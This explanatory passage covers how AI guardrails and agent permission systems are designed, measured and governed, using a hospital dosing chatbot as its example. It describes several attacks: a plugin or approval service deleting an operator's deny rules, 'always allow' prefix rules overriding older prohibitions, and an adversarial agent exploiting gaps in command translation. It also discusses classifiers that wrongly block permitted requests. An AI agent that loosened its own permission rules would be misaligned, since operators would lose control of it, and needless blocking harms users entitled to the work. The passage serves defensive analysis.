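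Tether's 74 false alarms show how a rule can be too broad. Fifty came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator may be glad to know about. Another 17 came from agents reading files marked secret, sometimes by accident. For example, a search through every folder opens the secret files too, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and restricts what it does next.

The better choice depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a wrong block. On the benchmark with most of the harmless runs, Claude Code's monitor with Tether's policy missed two of 145 attacks but wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless runs, compared with 5.0% for Tether. If one run in a thousand were an attack, an operator would have to consider a miss about 2,400 times as bad as a wrong block to prefer Tether. That could be reasonable when a miss means stolen patient records, though two misses are too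 few to estimate the ratio precisely.

The proofs also cover only the basic actions, not the software that translates real commands into them. A test with an adversarial agent exposed gaps in that translation, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

### What a guard has to be able to see

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove a general result that explains both Yang's failed rules and Tether's success. If two situations look the same to a guard, it must treat them the same. Suppose that the operator wants a guard that never accepts anything unacceptable. The most permissive such guard, $g^*$, accepts an observation $o$ only if every possible situation that would produce it is acceptable:

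$$g^*(o) = 1 \iff \text{every situation } w \text{ with } \text{obs}(w) = o \text{ is acceptable}$$

This guard makes no needless refusals only if situations that call for different decisions always look different.

The paper's example is an app that helps a woman renew her passport. The app checks her draft and is about to mark it ready, but she has just edited the form and nothing has recorded the edit. A guard with access only to the app's own log can't distinguish the old draft from the new one, so it must accept both or reject both. Further analysis of the same log won't help, but a service that reports edits solves the problem immediately.

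The parent and the nurse ask the same question about paracetamol, so a guardrail that receives only the text must refuse to tell either of them the dose if it is to be safe. The staff login distinguishes them, just as the current state of the system distinguished the cases in Choi and Kwon's scenarios. When a guardrail makes mistakes, the hospital should therefore check whether it was given the information it needed before paying for a better model.

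Alglave and Cousot also show that finding the smallest sufficient set of observations is a hard computational problem in general, but a hospital with five candidate fields can try all 31 combinations. Their theorem about explanations is more practical. A guard can truthfully give a reason for a refusal only if the reason holds in every situation the guard cannot distinguish from the current one. If it cannot distinguish a nurse who forgot to sign in from someone who is not a clinician, the refusal can truthfully read "We could not confirm that you are a clinician" but not "You are not a clinician."

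The theory assumes that the operator wants no wrong acceptances and can list the possible situations. Most guardrails allow some errors, and adding situations to the list can make the guard stricter but never looser. A hospital that tried to list every conceivable situation would end up with a chatbot that refused nearly every request.

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's new models, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models came back with extra limits that addressed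 the government's concerns.

### Who holds the settings

Companies that make models usually fix some limits and let developers or users change others. Google, for instance, has let developers using its Gemini API adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but not protections against content that endangers children. Other settings depend on who the user is. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages, apply its under-18 settings when unsure, and let adults prove their age. An adult mistaken for a teenager could therefore correct the error, but someone whose dialect was misjudged would have no similar way to do so.

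Anthropic goes further and sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June 2026. Fable was available to everyone, with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users saw a notice whenever a flagged request went to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved security organisations got Mythos, which didn't have the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Approval in one field therefore doesn't remove the safeguards in the other, which limits the damage if the company trusts the wrong person.

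Claude users have some control over what happens after a request is blocked, but not over what triggers the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, describes a setting that turns off the automatic switch to a weaker model. With the switch off, the classifiers still run, and a blocked request pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or chooses another model. Developers who use the API get no automatic switch unless they set one up. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a plain refusal whatever the settings.

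The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user may be blocked over text someone else wrote. Some of these blocks are probably hard for users to understand or avoid.

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions is not a false-positive rate, because it counts correct and mistaken triggers together. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. Mistaken triggers would be hard to identify, because at launch Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. When a student's question about cell division set off the classifier, the classifier may have correctly applied a policy that was too broad. The help page says that false-positive rates as of September 2026 were lowest for biology, copying attempts and the development of advanced language models, but it gives no numbers. Anthropic charges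 for requests that it blocks in those three categories before any output, including requests it blocks by mistake.

The August cut of about 85% in biology blocks came from a policy change, in which Anthropic revised the classifier's written rules with help from experts. Anthropic said users would see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. The figure comes from the company's own tests, and it isn't a false-positive rate because it counts all biology-related switches.

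Users also need to know that a limit exists, because they can report a wrong block only if they can see it. At launch, one of Fable's safeguards restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical account of the two models, includes a dated list of changes. The 11 June entry notes that an earlier version described the original safeguards.

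Even visible limits make a model harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private prompts because Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Keeping such records makes a guardrail easier to correct, but it can also discourage outsiders from testing it.

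### When an answer changes the rules

Permission to decide one case shouldn't automatically include permission to change the rule for later cases. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that several coding agents fail to keep the two permissions separate.

In Claude Code, the person running the agent (the operator) writes rules that allow some actions and deny others. A deny rule overrides any allow rule. If no rule covers an action, the agent asks for permission. Answering every question is tedious, so operators let plugins, approval services or phone apps reply for them. A reply can also include a change to the rules, such as "always allow this."

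Claude Code checked some replies that added permissions but let replies delete deny rules. A service that the operator trusted to answer one question could therefore remove a deny rule, and the rule stayed deleted in later sessions. The settings file doesn't record who wrote each rule, so the deletion looked like the operator's own edit.

Fei and colleagues work out exactly which changes such software can safely accept. Let $M(R)$ be the set of actions that the rules $R$ deny, and let $u(R)$ be the rules after an update. If the software doesn't know who wrote each rule, it may accept the update only if

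$$M(u(R)) \supseteq M(R)$$

Everything now forbidden therefore stays forbidden. Any rule might be the operator's, so the software must protect them all. As in the passport example, it has to treat situations with identical records the same way.

If the software records who wrote each rule, it can let each party delete only its own rules, without comparing what the rules mean. When an operator removes a plugin, the software can also remove the rules that the plugin added, as Google's Gemini CLI does. But knowing who wrote a rule doesn't help with a list of permitted websites, where any addition loosens the limit for everyone. Changes to that kind of list have to come from the operator.

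Checking each update on its own isn't enough, even with labels. Fei and colleagues prove that a series of changes that each appear harmless can together remove the operator's restriction. The cap on a baseline's total movement addresses a similar problem.

Some agents respond to "always allow" by permitting every command that starts with the same word, and in some of these agents a newer rule outranks an older one. A single reply can then override a prohibition that the operator wrote months ago, even though nobody deleted it. Software can prevent this by saving permission for only the exact action in question, or by never letting a saved permission outrank a deny rule.

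The evidence for these conditions is strong. They correctly predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive in all 13 permission designs examined, across ten agent systems. For four of the systems, the researchers wrote down their predictions before running the software. Of 70 tools that forward permission questions to a phone or web page, five, including Anthropic's Remote Control, passed on rule changes written there.

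The researchers added one check at the point where all replies arrive, and it preserved the operator's restrictions in every attack they ran and in 20,000 random simulated runs. Such a check would inconvenience few people, because only two of the 2,227 plugins they collected send rule changes. Until suppliers adopt one, operators can put their prohibitions in the settings that only an administrator can edit.

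The hospital needs the same separation. If a nurse can release a wrongly blocked reply, the release button should apply only to that reply. An "always allow" button should send a proposal to the pharmacist who owns the rule.

### Approving, recording and undoing changes

The right approver depends on how much harm a bad change could do and how easily the hospital could reverse it. One possible arrangement would be:

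| Limit | Who may change it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse takes over if a child is hard to wake | Medical director | A second doctor agrees |
| Rules on weight-based doses | Chief pharmacist | The guard passes its test replies |
| Threshold for signed-in nurses | Guardrail team | It stays within an approved range |
| Tone and reading level | Ward manager | The software records the change |
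| A single blocked reply | Nurse on duty | The rule stays as it was |

Tightening a limit in an emergency should need fewer approvals than loosening one, because a dangerous reply can do harm within minutes. But blocking acceptable replies does harm too, so an emergency restriction should expire unless someone with authority renews it.

The software should log every verdict with a version number that covers everything that affects it: the policy, prompt, guard model, thresholds and calibration set. Temporal's sample record keeps the reasons for a verdict but has no field for a version. If the hospital reworded a rule in March, someone investigating a block in June would need the version number to know which wording applied.

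The hospital also has to undo changes as a bundle. If it returned to an old guard model but kept the new model's threshold, it would be running an untested combination. It can't undo a change at all if it depends on a supplier's model and the supplier has withdrawn the old version. Temporal's code, for example, treats a request to a retired model as a permanent failure. The hospital should therefore keep a tested alternative, or run a guard model that it can store itself.

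Software can check a proposed change to a formal policy before anyone approves it. An operator using Tether can write down a condition such as "secret data never reaches the agent" and ask a language model either to prove that the new rules guarantee it or to find a counterexample. Lean then checks the result. Sistla and colleagues established seven such guarantees for their own policy of 24 rules. Writing a workable policy still takes time. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years of work, which supports Kaplow's point about the effort that rules require.

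### Laws that approve the update procedure in advance

Monthly recalibration would be impractical if a regulator had to approve every new threshold. But if the regulator approved only the first version, later updates could turn the product into something the regulator had never examined. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

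Under the guidance, a plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the health chatbot's guardrail, a plan might let the manufacturer recalibrate the threshold every month on 999 newly labelled acceptable replies. It might require that the new version catch at least 57 of 60 saved dosing errors, and that the manufacturer restore the old version if wrong blocks exceeded 2%. The manufacturer could then make these updates without a new submission. Extending the chatbot to chemotherapy doses would fall outside the plan.

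Testing every version on the same saved dosing errors guards against the gradual losses seen in the 2019 simulations of approval policies. The manufacturer would still have to add new kinds of error to the set as it found them.

The scheme applies only to medical devices, so it does not cover a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. It may cover software that calculates a child's dose, depending on who uses the software and what the manufacturer claims about it.

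The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in that assessment, so a scheduled manual recalibration could also be exempt.

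Most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, though one that counts as a medical device may be. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Once they do, a hospital that substantially modifies one will take on the provider's legal duties. Before changing thresholds, the hospital should find out which changes its supplier's assessment already covers.
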